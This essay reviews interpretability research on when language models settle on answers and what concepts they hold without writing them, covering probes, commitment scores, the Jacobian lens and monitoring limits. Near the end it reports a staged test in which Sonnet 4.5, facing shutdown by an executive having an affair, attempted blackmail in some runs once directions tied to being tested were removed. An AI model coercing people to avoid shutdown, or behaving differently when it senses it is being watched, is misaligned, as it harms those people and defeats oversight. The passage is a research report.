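On tasks that require calculation, the answer tends to become readable only near the end of the model's reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to transform a single token's hidden state so that the model's own output layer could predict the final answer from it. They applied this method to 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained to reason concisely on those tasks.

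In the parity task, the model read a sequence of digits and decided whether a particular digit occurred an even or odd number of times. The 7-billion-parameter model counted through the sequence in writing. The probe's accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. In another task, the model had to decide whether two points in a list of connections belonged to the same loop. The answer became readable only after the model had traced a complete path or loop.

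Both models did little better than guess on parity when they had to answer without reasoning, so they evidently couldn't work it out before writing anything, even though the prompt contains the whole sequence of digits. On simpler tasks, Xu and colleagues found some early signal, which they describe as a coarse gist that comes from pattern matching, but the prediction still became stable only near the end. It may have settled late partly because of the method, since their probe reads one token at a time, and Boppana and colleagues' linear probes failed when they read single tokens.

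A test that needs no probe also suggests that models settle on their answers late. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had two Qwen2.5 models solve 200 GSM8K problems, cut each solution off after every step, and asked for the answer immediately. The table shows how often that answer was correct.

| Steps written | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
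| 2 | 14% | 8% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% |
| 4 | 24% | 16% |
| Complete solution | 56% | 49% |

After one step, the 3B model gave only about 4% of the correct answers it would eventually reach. This *prefix-branch* test also forces an answer, so the choice of probe can't explain the contrast with MMLU. The contrast fits a distinction between recalling an answer and calculating one, although Garcia's models are also far smaller than DeepSeek-R1. Because the test counts only correct answers, it would miss a model that settled early on a wrong number.

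In another experiment, Garcia gave models a correct worked solution whose last line stated a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer in all 200 cases and the 3B model in 63% of 500, but the 32B model did so in only 1% of 100. So when a small model is forced to answer late in its reasoning, just after writing "so the answer is 12", it may only be copying the 12 from the text.

### Timing the answer step by step

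In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find when nine models settled on an answer during their reasoning on seven benchmarks. They applied the logit lens at the end of each written step and counted the model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3. They also checked whether the text had stated that answer by that step. The lens and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. They sorted the disagreements into overlapping types, and 58.0% of the 168,302 cases they flagged were steps at which the lens reading hardly changed. They interpret these as steps the model wrote after it had already committed to an answer.

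The agreement figure is hard to interpret. Suppose a response has ten steps and states its answer only in the last. The lens would agree with the text on nine steps if it never detected the answer, and on one if it always did. Neither figure would show when the model settled on its answer. Something like this may have happened on MMLU-Pro, where agreement was 0.895 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.193 for the 14B model and 0.897 for the 32B model. It seems more likely that the lens works differently on the 14B model than that this model alone reasons so differently from the smaller and larger ones.

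The measure also follows the correct answer rather than the one the model gives, so it can't detect a commitment to a wrong answer. In the upper layers, the logit lens nearly measures the probability of the next token, so a high reading there may mean that the model is about to write the answer.

To support their interpretation, Li and colleagues replaced the text of the steps that fell only into the "already committed" type, and accuracy changed by just 0.2 percentage points. This suggests that the model didn't need that text, but Garcia's experiments give a reason for caution. When Garcia corrupted the last third of worked solutions, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points if that third included the line stating the answer, and by only 4 points in versions without that line. A model that copies its answer from one line can tolerate changes elsewhere, even to steps it needed when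 it first worked the answer out.

### Scoring "yes" against "no"

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines commitment without a probe, using the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. Having the model finish its response from each point would not work if it always picks the most probable token, because it would reproduce the text it had already written and seem committed from the start.

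For a possible continuation $y$, such as a complete line that ends in "yes", they add up the log-probabilities of its tokens given the text so far, $\xi$:

$$S(y \mid \xi) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid \xi, y_{<t})$$

If there are several ways to express an answer, they add the probabilities of these before taking the logarithm. The score is the difference between the two answers:

$$\delta(\xi) = S(\text{yes} \mid \xi) - S(\text{no} \mid \xi)$$

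A positive score favours "yes". If we consider only the two answers, the probability of "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-\delta})$.

In the main task, Qwen3-4B has to say whether the sum of four numbers is even. It fills in five lines, which give the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of the last two, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and the verdict. Take the numbers 3, 4, 6 and 2, with invented scores:

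| Text just written | Score | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = 7 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 6 + 2 = 8 | −0.6 | 35% |
| total = 15 | −3.0 | 5% |
| parity = odd | −12.0 | almost 0 |

After "total = 15", the model is very unlikely to skip a line and give its verdict immediately. If the log-probability of doing so is −23 for "yes" and −20 for "no", the score is −23 − (−20) = −3. Both continuations are improbable, but the score depends only on the ratio of their probabilities.

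The *answer onset* is the first token at which a simple program can read the verdict from the text, in this case "no". The *commitment time* is the first token before the onset at which the score favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of 88%) and after which the favoured answer doesn't change before the onset. With $a_t$ for the answer favoured at token $t$ and $a^\star$ for the eventual answer,

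$$\tau_{\text{commit}} = \min\{\,t < \tau_{\text{onset}} : a_t = a^\star,\ |\delta_t| \ge 2,\ a_s = a^\star \text{ for all } t \le s < \tau_{\text{onset}}\,\}$$

The *lead* is $\tau_{\text{onset}} - \tau_{\text{commit}}$. In the example, the score after the first line is large enough but favours the wrong answer. The model commits at "15". If "15" is token 30 and "no" is token 43, the lead is 13 tokens.

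Zhang and colleagues ran 96 problems in each of three versions of the parity task, and 64 problems on whether one sum was larger than another. They later repeated the experiment with stricter control of the output format.

| Task | Mean onset (token) | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Parity, reworded | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Parity, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
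| Comparison of two sums | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The leads of 17 to 31 tokens in the main experiment may not show an early decision, because the parity template reveals the answer before the last line. Once the model has written "odd", any reader can tell that the verdict will be "no", but the program doesn't register the answer until the last line. The median lead in the parity tasks was only 9 or 10 tokens. A lead of 3.5 tokens is about the distance from "odd" to "no" in the original template, so in the stricter run the score may have settled only after the text had revealed the answer.

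The comparison task is better evidence of an early preference. In the main experiment, the score settled about five tokens into the response on average, when the model had barely begun the first sum. People can often see which of two sums is larger without adding exactly, and the model may use a similar estimate. An estimate can't determine parity, because changing any of the numbers by 1 reverses the answer. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that coarse signals appear early and exact answers appear late.

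The comparison task also shows that the score tracks the model's own answer and not the truth. The model got ten of the 64 comparisons wrong, and in eight of these the score settled on the wrong answer before the verdict, by a mean of 18.6 tokens. This is what we would expect from a measure of commitment, but not from a probe for correctness.

Like a forced answer, the score depends on what the model would output if the verdict came next. After "total = 15", the model can work out the parity while it processes the hypothetical verdict line, even if the hidden state at "15" contains no preference. To test for a preference in that state, the researchers trained a linear formula to predict the score from the hidden state at layer 21 of 36. On held-out problems in the three parity versions, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.93 to 0.96, so the hidden state usually contains the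 preference by the time the scoring starts. But a formula trained on the other versions reached a correlation of only 0.44 on the reworded prompt, so a monitor trained on one format may not work on another.

Steering had little effect. Zhang and colleagues pushed the state at layer 24 along the direction that predicts the score. At the strongest setting, 68% of scores moved the intended way, but the average shift was 0.115, while scores were on average 2.58 away from the point where the favoured answer changes. The favoured answer changed in 1.6% of cases, and the model's written answer never changed. The intervention was too weak to show whether a larger change in the score would alter the output. It may also have failed because the model can recompute the answer from the sums in the text.

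### Commitment seen with hindsight

Nobody can identify the commitment time while the model is still writing, because the definition depends on the eventual answer and on the preference not changing again. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that can be applied during writing. It counts the model as committed once the score's absolute value is at least 2 and the last three scores favour the same answer. In the three parity tasks, the rule picked the eventual answer 51% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. Its conditions were usually met within the first token or two, when the model already had a strong preference that it later reversed. In the comparison task, where the score changed sides less often, the rule was right 95% of the time.

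Rules tuned on some of the stricter-format responses did much better when tested on the others, with 90% to 100% accuracy and average leads of 6 to 18 tokens. For the parity tasks, however, the tuned rules applied only once the response was at least 65% complete. That point is easy to locate in a fixed template, but a monitor couldn't measure how far along a free-form response was. The test sets were also small, with 19 to 29 responses each.

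The hindsight built into the definition also creates some lead by itself. Any score that changes sides has a last change, after which the favoured answer stays the same. If a score changes sides four times at random points in a 43-token response, the changes divide the response into five stretches, so the last one averages 43/5 = 8.6 tokens. In the original parity task, the score changed sides 4.3 times on average. The mean lead of 17.4 tokens is clearly longer than the rough estimate of 8.6, but the median of 10 is not far above it. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their leads with such a baseline, which they could calculate by moving the changes in each response to random positions.

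### The next word as a rival explanation

Suppose a model writes "Anna had a key, but she left early, so it was Ben". Just before each name, its hidden state has to favour that name because it is the next word. "Ben" is also the final answer, so a probe for the final answer could do well just before "Ben" by detecting only the next word.

An experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* separates the two by looking at places like the one before "Anna". In an artificial task, Qwen3.5-4B had to follow rules to pick one of several named candidates. Each candidate appears once in the problem, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features don't reveal the answer. The model wrote out its reasoning as ordinary text and was right 98.7% of the time.

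The researchers kept the 353 correct responses that mentioned a wrong candidate, or *distractor*, before mentioning the right one. They read the hidden state at the token just before the first distractor and trained the same type of probe on it twice, once to predict the candidate the model was about to name and once to predict its final answer.

The first version was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%. These figures have different chance levels. The final answer can be any of the $K$ candidates, so a guess succeeds with probability $1/K$, which averages 0.186 over the problems. The next candidate is always a wrong one at these positions, so a probe that had learned only to rule out the right answer would succeed with probability $1/(K-1)$, or 0.234 on average. The *emission gap* subtracts each chance level and compares what remains:

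$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = (0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) = 0.732 - 0.035 = 0.697$$

The published value is 0.696, and rounding can explain the difference. The 0.035 for the final answer is 1.7 standard errors above chance, below the researchers' preset threshold of three. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with 86.7% for the next candidate, 24.0% for the final answer and a gap of 0.575.

The main analysis used the last layer, where the next token is easiest to read, but the gap also appeared in earlier layers. At layer 16 of 32, neither the next candidate nor the final answer was readable. From layer 20 onward, the next candidate was readable at least 90% of the time, while the final answer stayed close to chance.

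The final answer did become readable just before the model wrote it. Sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, the probe was right 18.2% of the time, about chance. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the mention and 85.7% one token before, then fell back to 38.9% two tokens after. The fall makes it hard to interpret the rise as a build-up towards a decision, because a model should not be less settled on a conclusion it has just stated.

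A low score for the final answer could mean the probe isn't sensitive enough. To check, the researchers added the right candidate's vector to the hidden states at different strengths. The probe recovered it 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth. The unmodified states gave 22.1%, so any natural signal in the same direction was weaker than the faintest one they added. The model could still represent its answer in a form this probe can't read.

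Another possible explanation is that the model had no answer yet. The task requires several steps, and the model may still have been working through them at the first distractor. In that case, we would expect the low score from Xu and colleagues' parity results. The experiment shows that the next word can produce a very strong signal where no final answer is detectable, so we can't take a probe's success close to the mention of a candidate as evidence of a decision. It doesn't show that successful answer probes elsewhere were detecting the next word.

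The researchers also tried to change which candidate the model named next. They took the layer-20 state from just before the model named one distractor and inserted it just before the model named another. The model then named the first distractor in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the inserted state came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, close to the 0.3% without any swap. The state evidently controlled which name came next but had little effect on the final answer. However, this test was exploratory and replaced only one state at one layer, so the model had plenty of opportunity to recover the correct answer from the rest of the text.

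### When the final answer is easier to read

The same researchers found the opposite pattern in a second setting. They let Qwen3-8B reason at length on MMLU questions and used an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues, covering all the text so far. They tested every position in the reasoning where the next option letter appeared within 64 tokens and differed from the model's final answer.

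Both the next letter and the final answer were readable this time, but the final answer was much more readable. Over 467 questions, the probe at layer 22 beat always guessing the most common letter by 23.0 percentage points for the next letter and 62.8 points for the final answer. The next-letter margin minus the final-answer margin is −39.8 points, whereas this difference was positive in the artificial task.

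This probe can't have been reading only the next letter, because the positions were chosen so that the next letter was a different one. It also wasn't just copying from the text, because it was already 40.2 points better than the constant guess before the model had mentioned any option letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. A probe that only detected the correct option would have failed on these questions, so this result addresses one of the doubts about Boppana and colleagues' probes. It doesn't show when the model committed to an answer, because the signal could be an early tendency that the reasoning can still overturn.

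The sizes of the two signals are also not directly comparable. The final answer is the same at every position in a response, so a probe needs to identify it only once, whereas the next letter keeps changing. Predicting the same letter at every position would be right about the next letter only 57.7% of the time, even with the best letter chosen for each question.

Nobody knows why the order reverses, because the two experiments differ in too many ways. The second used another model, other questions, another type of probe and more positions, and it let the model think at length before answering. The researchers tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by running both models on both tasks with the second method. On the artificial task, the probes for the next candidate didn't train properly in either model, so half of the comparison was unusable. The same information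 had been easy to read with the simpler probe, so these failures don't show that the hidden states lacked it.

On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer, by 0.356 at layer 19. The next candidate had dominated in this same model on the artificial task, so a difference between the models is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers treat the MMLU result as exploratory because they wrote the rules for it after an earlier check had failed. I suspect the task matters most, because the model often has a likely answer before it starts to write on MMLU but has to work one out on the artificial task. However, the type of probe changed along with the task, and an attention probe is better suited to a target that stays the same throughout the text.

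The simplest way to apply this to DeepSeek-R1 would be to repeat Boppana and colleagues' test only at positions where the model is about to name an option that it later rejects. If the probe can decode the final answer at those positions, the next word can't explain its success. Showing that the model has committed to that answer would still require an intervention, as it would for tool calls.

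## Concepts a model holds without writing them

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, to write "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the model's hidden states contained a representation of "orange", a word that doesn't appear in the sentence.

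"Orange" was not the next word, so the next-word explanation that casts doubt on some answer probes doesn't apply here.

### The Jacobian lens

The researchers, who work at Anthropic, found "orange" with the *Jacobian lens*, which Wang and Reid also applied to looped models. The lens estimates how a hidden state affects the model's later output. Suppose we change one entry of the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ very slightly, and record how much each entry of the top layer's state changes, at that position and at later ones. Repeating this for every entry gives a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 pieces of text:

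$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $L$ is the top layer and $t'$ is any position from $t$ onwards. To read a hidden state, the lens puts this average matrix in place of all the remaining layers and then applies the model's own output layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

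The derivatives in any one text depend on how the model uses the information in that text. Averaging over many texts keeps mostly the effects that recur. A high score for "orange" therefore means that such a state tends to make the model write "orange" at some point, not that the model is about to write it.

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, so it makes no correction for the format of the middle layers. The lenses gave different results on a prompt that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only meaningless fragments below layer 58 (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, so this is 58% of the way up). The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, without the intermediate steps.

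The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so it's a poor choice for anyone who wants only that prediction. It can also show only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, so it showed "blackmail", for example, only as "black".

The lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. There are more directions than the hidden state has dimensions, so a sum of enough of them could produce any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of states formed by adding positive amounts of a few directions, usually no more than 25. A hidden state's J-space component is the state in this set nearest to it. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

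### Intermediate steps of silent reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider". The lens showed "spider" in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. To test whether the model used it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant" in the hidden states. If $V$ contains the two lens directions as columns and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, the swap is

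$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The two numbers in $c$ measure how strongly the state contains each concept, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. If "spider" has a strength of 5 and "ant" a strength of 1, the new state has "spider" at 1 and "ant" at 5, and everything unrelated to the two directions stays the same. After the swap, the model answered "6" instead of "8".

On 50 prompts of this kind, replacing the intermediate concept with a random alternative from the same category produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier in depth than swapping the answer itself. This suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer, and that the swap didn't work merely because the "spider" direction already contains some "8" and the "ant"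 direction some "6".

Lens directions are chosen for their effect on output, so changing them should change the output. A stronger test is whether the rest of the hidden state can do the same. The researchers built a separate representation of each intermediate concept by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied it, then split it into its J-space component and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, although it made up only about 10% to 15% of the representation's variance. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. Most of the effect therefore passed through the J-space, even when the change began outside it.

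An arithmetic problem with several steps shows the order of the computation more clearly. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49. At the last token, 21 first ranked top in the lens around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching confirmed this order, since changing the representation of 21 changed the answer only around layer 71, changing 42 did so around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Lu and colleagues had found no such order in the looped model Huginn.

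An experiment on Sonnet 4.5 gave a further sign that later steps use these numbers. Replacing 42 with 63 made the answer 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, while replacing 21 with 63 favoured 133 (63 × 2 + 7). If the swap had only pushed a number towards the output, both changes should have favoured the same answer. However, swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space.

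Outsiders can't repeat these interventions on Claude, but Gurnee and colleagues have published their code and prompts. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited responses, includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Wang and Reid also used the lens on an open model, Ouro, and found the unwritten intermediate concept "Italy".

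### Thinking of one thing while writing another

In the citrus experiment, the lens readings changed with depth. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the readings in some middle layers included words that describe the task, such as "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagine". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and the final layers switched to "edly", the next token. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readings moved from "arithmetic" to "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly".

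Over many trials, the target ranked first about zero percent of the time when the prompt didn't mention it, and far more often when the prompt told the model to think about it. The rate also tended to rise with model size. A trial counted as a success if the target ranked first at any layer and position. This rule is generous, but the near-zero rate for unmentioned targets shows that it rarely produced false successes.

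A stricter control weakens the claim that the instruction caused the model to hold the concept. Naming the target in the prompt, without telling the model to think about it, was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials. Telling the model to focus on the target made it appear only modestly more often, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference compared with naming alone. Only instructions that described the target as irrelevant clearly reduced its presence. The model can therefore suppress a concept to some degree, but much of what looks like deliberate concentration may be a lingering effect of having read the word.

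The arithmetic example is harder to explain this way, because "nine" and "seven" don't appear in "3² − 2". The model must have computed them, though it might have done so without the instruction.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether such instructions change how the model processes the text itself. They showed it JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose in the lens, but a probe for real Python code, with its J-space component removed, stayed near its baseline. A monitor that read only the lens would therefore get the programming language wrong. This result and similar tests on tense, part of speech and capital letters suggest that an instruction can add a label to the hidden state without changing the model's underlying representation of the text.

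### What still works without the J-space

To see which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, across a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't simply prevent it from writing its answer. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model's translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

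Scores on MMLU, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Scores on GSM8K maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered at once, presumably because writing the steps left it less to represent internally.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the altered model as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This overstates the results, since MMLU includes difficult academic questions. The MMLU result also doesn't show that the model makes multiple-choice decisions outside the J-space, because the researchers spared likely next tokens, which would usually include the answer letters.

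The same information can affect one task and not another. In eight foreign-language passages, including one in Spanish, the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, use it in an inference or continue the text. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens. The model called the language French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When told to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

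They interpret this as a difference between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. But the swap didn't change the passage's hidden states, and the model could have taken the language directly from those when it continued the text. The experiment shows that the model didn't need the swapped label for that task, though it may have needed the same label elsewhere.

A test on line lengths avoids this problem because the researchers applied the swap at every position. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke them in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the model had to report a line's length, numbers appeared, and replacing those in the forties with the corresponding numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't move the line breaks. The model therefore uses information that this lens doesn't show to prepare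 for the end of a line, and a monitor based on the J-space would miss it.

Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic if the model can still do it without the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be true by definition.

### Does a concept appear suddenly?

The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about layer 38, its readings concentrate on a few meaningful words, and from about layer 92 they mainly predict the next token. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that concepts may form around layer 38, or may form earlier, where the lens can't read them.

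The researchers compare the J-space to the *global workspace*, a proposed system in the brain that makes selected information available to many separate processes. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, after several exchanges with one of the researchers. In it, they describe *ignition*, a sudden, self-amplifying and sustained rise in brain activity about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus that reaches awareness. A weaker stimulus produces activity that soon dies away. Close to the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't, so responses fall into two groups with few in between.

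Dehaene and Naccache wrote that "ignition remains to be fully demonstrated" in the model. They proposed gradually varying the strength of an input to see whether the J-space's response was all-or-none while earlier layers changed smoothly.

Gurnee and colleagues report a closely related test on ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries, A and B:

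$$e_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They then measured where the resulting hidden state lay on the line from the state for pure B (0) to the state for pure A (1). In early layers, this value rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to 0 until $\alpha$ reached a threshold, then switched to nearly 1. This measurement doesn't use the Jacobian lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at that depth.

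The switch is sharp as the mixture changes, but it develops more gradually across layers. The range of $\alpha$ over which the value rose from 0.1 to 0.9 narrowed steeply between about layers 21 and 42, a fifth of the network. The J-space component sharpened somewhat earlier than the rest. We therefore can't conclude that a concept switches on at a single layer.

At the most ambiguous mixture for each pair of countries, the J-space components in the middle layers also fell into two groups, one near each country. This resembles the brain result, but the brain experiments repeated the same stimulus, whereas the model's results came from 40 different sentences. If one sentence switches at $\alpha = 0.45$ and another at 0.55, a mixture of 0.5 will produce A in the first and B in the second. This variation between sentences is enough to create two groups, even though each sentence always gives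 the same result.

The model may also be correcting an odd input rather than choosing between two interpretations. Its training never included a vector made of half of one country's embedding and half of another's, and the early layers may convert such a vector to the nearest familiar word. A more natural test would be to gradually weaken a clue in ordinary text, or to lower the contrast of an image as Dehaene and Naccache suggest.

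Dehaene and Naccache accept that the new results show a quick transition to an all-or-none representation, but they still see the lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference from the brain. Within one forward pass, no later layer can strengthen an earlier one, and a representation can persist just because nothing erases it. They grant that depth could stand in for time and that writing and rereading tokens creates a kind of loop. The model therefore has a reasonable counterpart to ignition's threshold, but there is no good evidence that it has a counterpart to ignition's self-sustaining activity.

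### How long a concept stays

In the middle layers, the lens's top-ranked word tends to stay the same across more tokens than expected by chance. In the early and final layers, it changes almost as often as it would if the positions were shuffled.

Gurnee and colleagues measured persistence more directly by having the model read lists of 80 words. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the lens's top 25 at any layer from 38 to 92. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at each comma, and the older ones dropped out. At a single layer, one or two were present.

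In lists from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words appeared in the lens after the model had read the first few, including many it hadn't read yet. The lens was therefore showing the category rather than a memory of each word. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. How long a word stays depends mainly on whether the topic continues, so its persistence is weak evidence that the model is keeping it for later use.

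A concept can also disappear at one token and reappear at another. When the model had to hold a concept and work out a sum while copying a sentence, the two rarely appeared at the same token. If one was present at a token, the other was also present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired separate runs. Two concepts held without a sum appeared together about as often as the control predicted. The answer to the sum ranked in the top five on 72% of trials when the model also had to hold a concept, compared with 95% when it didn't. Dehaene and Naccache see this as a sign of limited capacity, but consider it unclear whether the limit resembles the human one.

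Attention can still retrieve a concept that has disappeared from the current hidden state. To show this, the researchers added the direction for "lightning" to Sonnet 4.5's hidden states while it read a question about whether it could detect a thought inserted there. The model named lightning only when its reply had to identify the thought. In a test of many concepts, switching off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads best suited to copying lens directions reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads did not reduce them.

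Dehaene and Naccache suggested another test of persistence, based on experiments in which people and animals must connect two events separated by a delay. The model reads sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made it harder for the model to predict the last word after longer gaps, but not when the first and last words were adjacent.

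### Held, ready to be said or guiding a plan

We can call a concept *held* if it is readable at a position where the model isn't about to write it, as "orange" was during the copied sentence. It is *ready to be said* if the right question would make the model say it. It *guides a plan* if it shapes the words that lead up to it, which is backward planning. A high score in the Jacobian lens doesn't distinguish these cases, because the lens averages effects on the current token and all later ones.

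Gurnee and colleagues showed how a model can use a concept without saying it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 clues to a concept, such as croissants and the Louvre for France, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from layers 38 to 54 hardly affected how well the model named France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. The model evidently used the earlier representation to avoid the word and the later one to say it.

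The researchers had the model think of a sport and then name it, to show that a concept is ready to be said. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and swapping this for "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". This is a fairly weak test of advance preparation, because the name was the next token and the lens directions promote words by design. The "lightning" experiment is a stronger test because the concept entered the hidden states well before the model reported it.

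The evidence for planning is weaker. In a couplet, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, as we would expect if the concept guided a plan. But this is a single example, and "morning light" may be a stored phrase, as "an accountant" might be. "Spider" clearly affects the answer, but it isn't a plan because the model isn't preparing to write that word.

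The distinction matters most when the concept is alarming. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned from a company's emails that an executive who was about to shut the model down was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage", "black" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed directions associated with being tested, it did so in 13. A monitor that treated "leverage" and "black" as a plan would have raised a false alarm about the unmodified model, although the words did correspond to an opportunity that the modified model sometimes took.

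## Telling a build-up from steady background activity

A strong signal just before a choice may have been equally strong when the model had nothing to choose. For example, animal names were readable inside Sonnet 4.5 while it read a list of animals, although it wasn't about to write any of them. A signal can also grow for reasons unrelated to the choice, such as a change of topic or the larger vectors in higher layers.

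### A score for movement

One way to look for a build-up is to measure how much the hidden states change while a model works. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, define two distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^{\ell} - h_{t-1}^{\ell} \rVert_2 \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^{\ell} - h_t^{\ell-1} \rVert_2$$

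Here $h_t^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. $\Delta_{\text{time}}$ compares neighbouring tokens at the same layer, and $\Delta_{\text{layer}}$ compares neighbouring layers at the same token.

In Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, both distances tended to be larger in responses that reached the correct answer. The difference was clearest near the end of the response. For $\Delta_{\text{time}}$ it covered many of the higher layers, and for $\Delta_{\text{layer}}$ only a few. Furuya and Tanimura therefore use $\Delta_{\text{layer}}$ to decide how much each layer counts:

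$$W[t,\ell] = \frac{\exp(\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell]/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,k]/\tau)}$$

$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W[t,\ell]\,\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell]$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\tau$, set to 1 in the paper, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the layer with the largest change. The name is short for *Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition*. The score needs no training and gives one number for each response.

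The next table shows how well StALT separates correct from wrong responses, as AUROC, next to a rule that simply prefers shorter responses.

| Model | MATH-500: StALT | MATH-500: shorter is better | MMLU-Pro science and maths: StALT | MMLU-Pro science and maths: shorter is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
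| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

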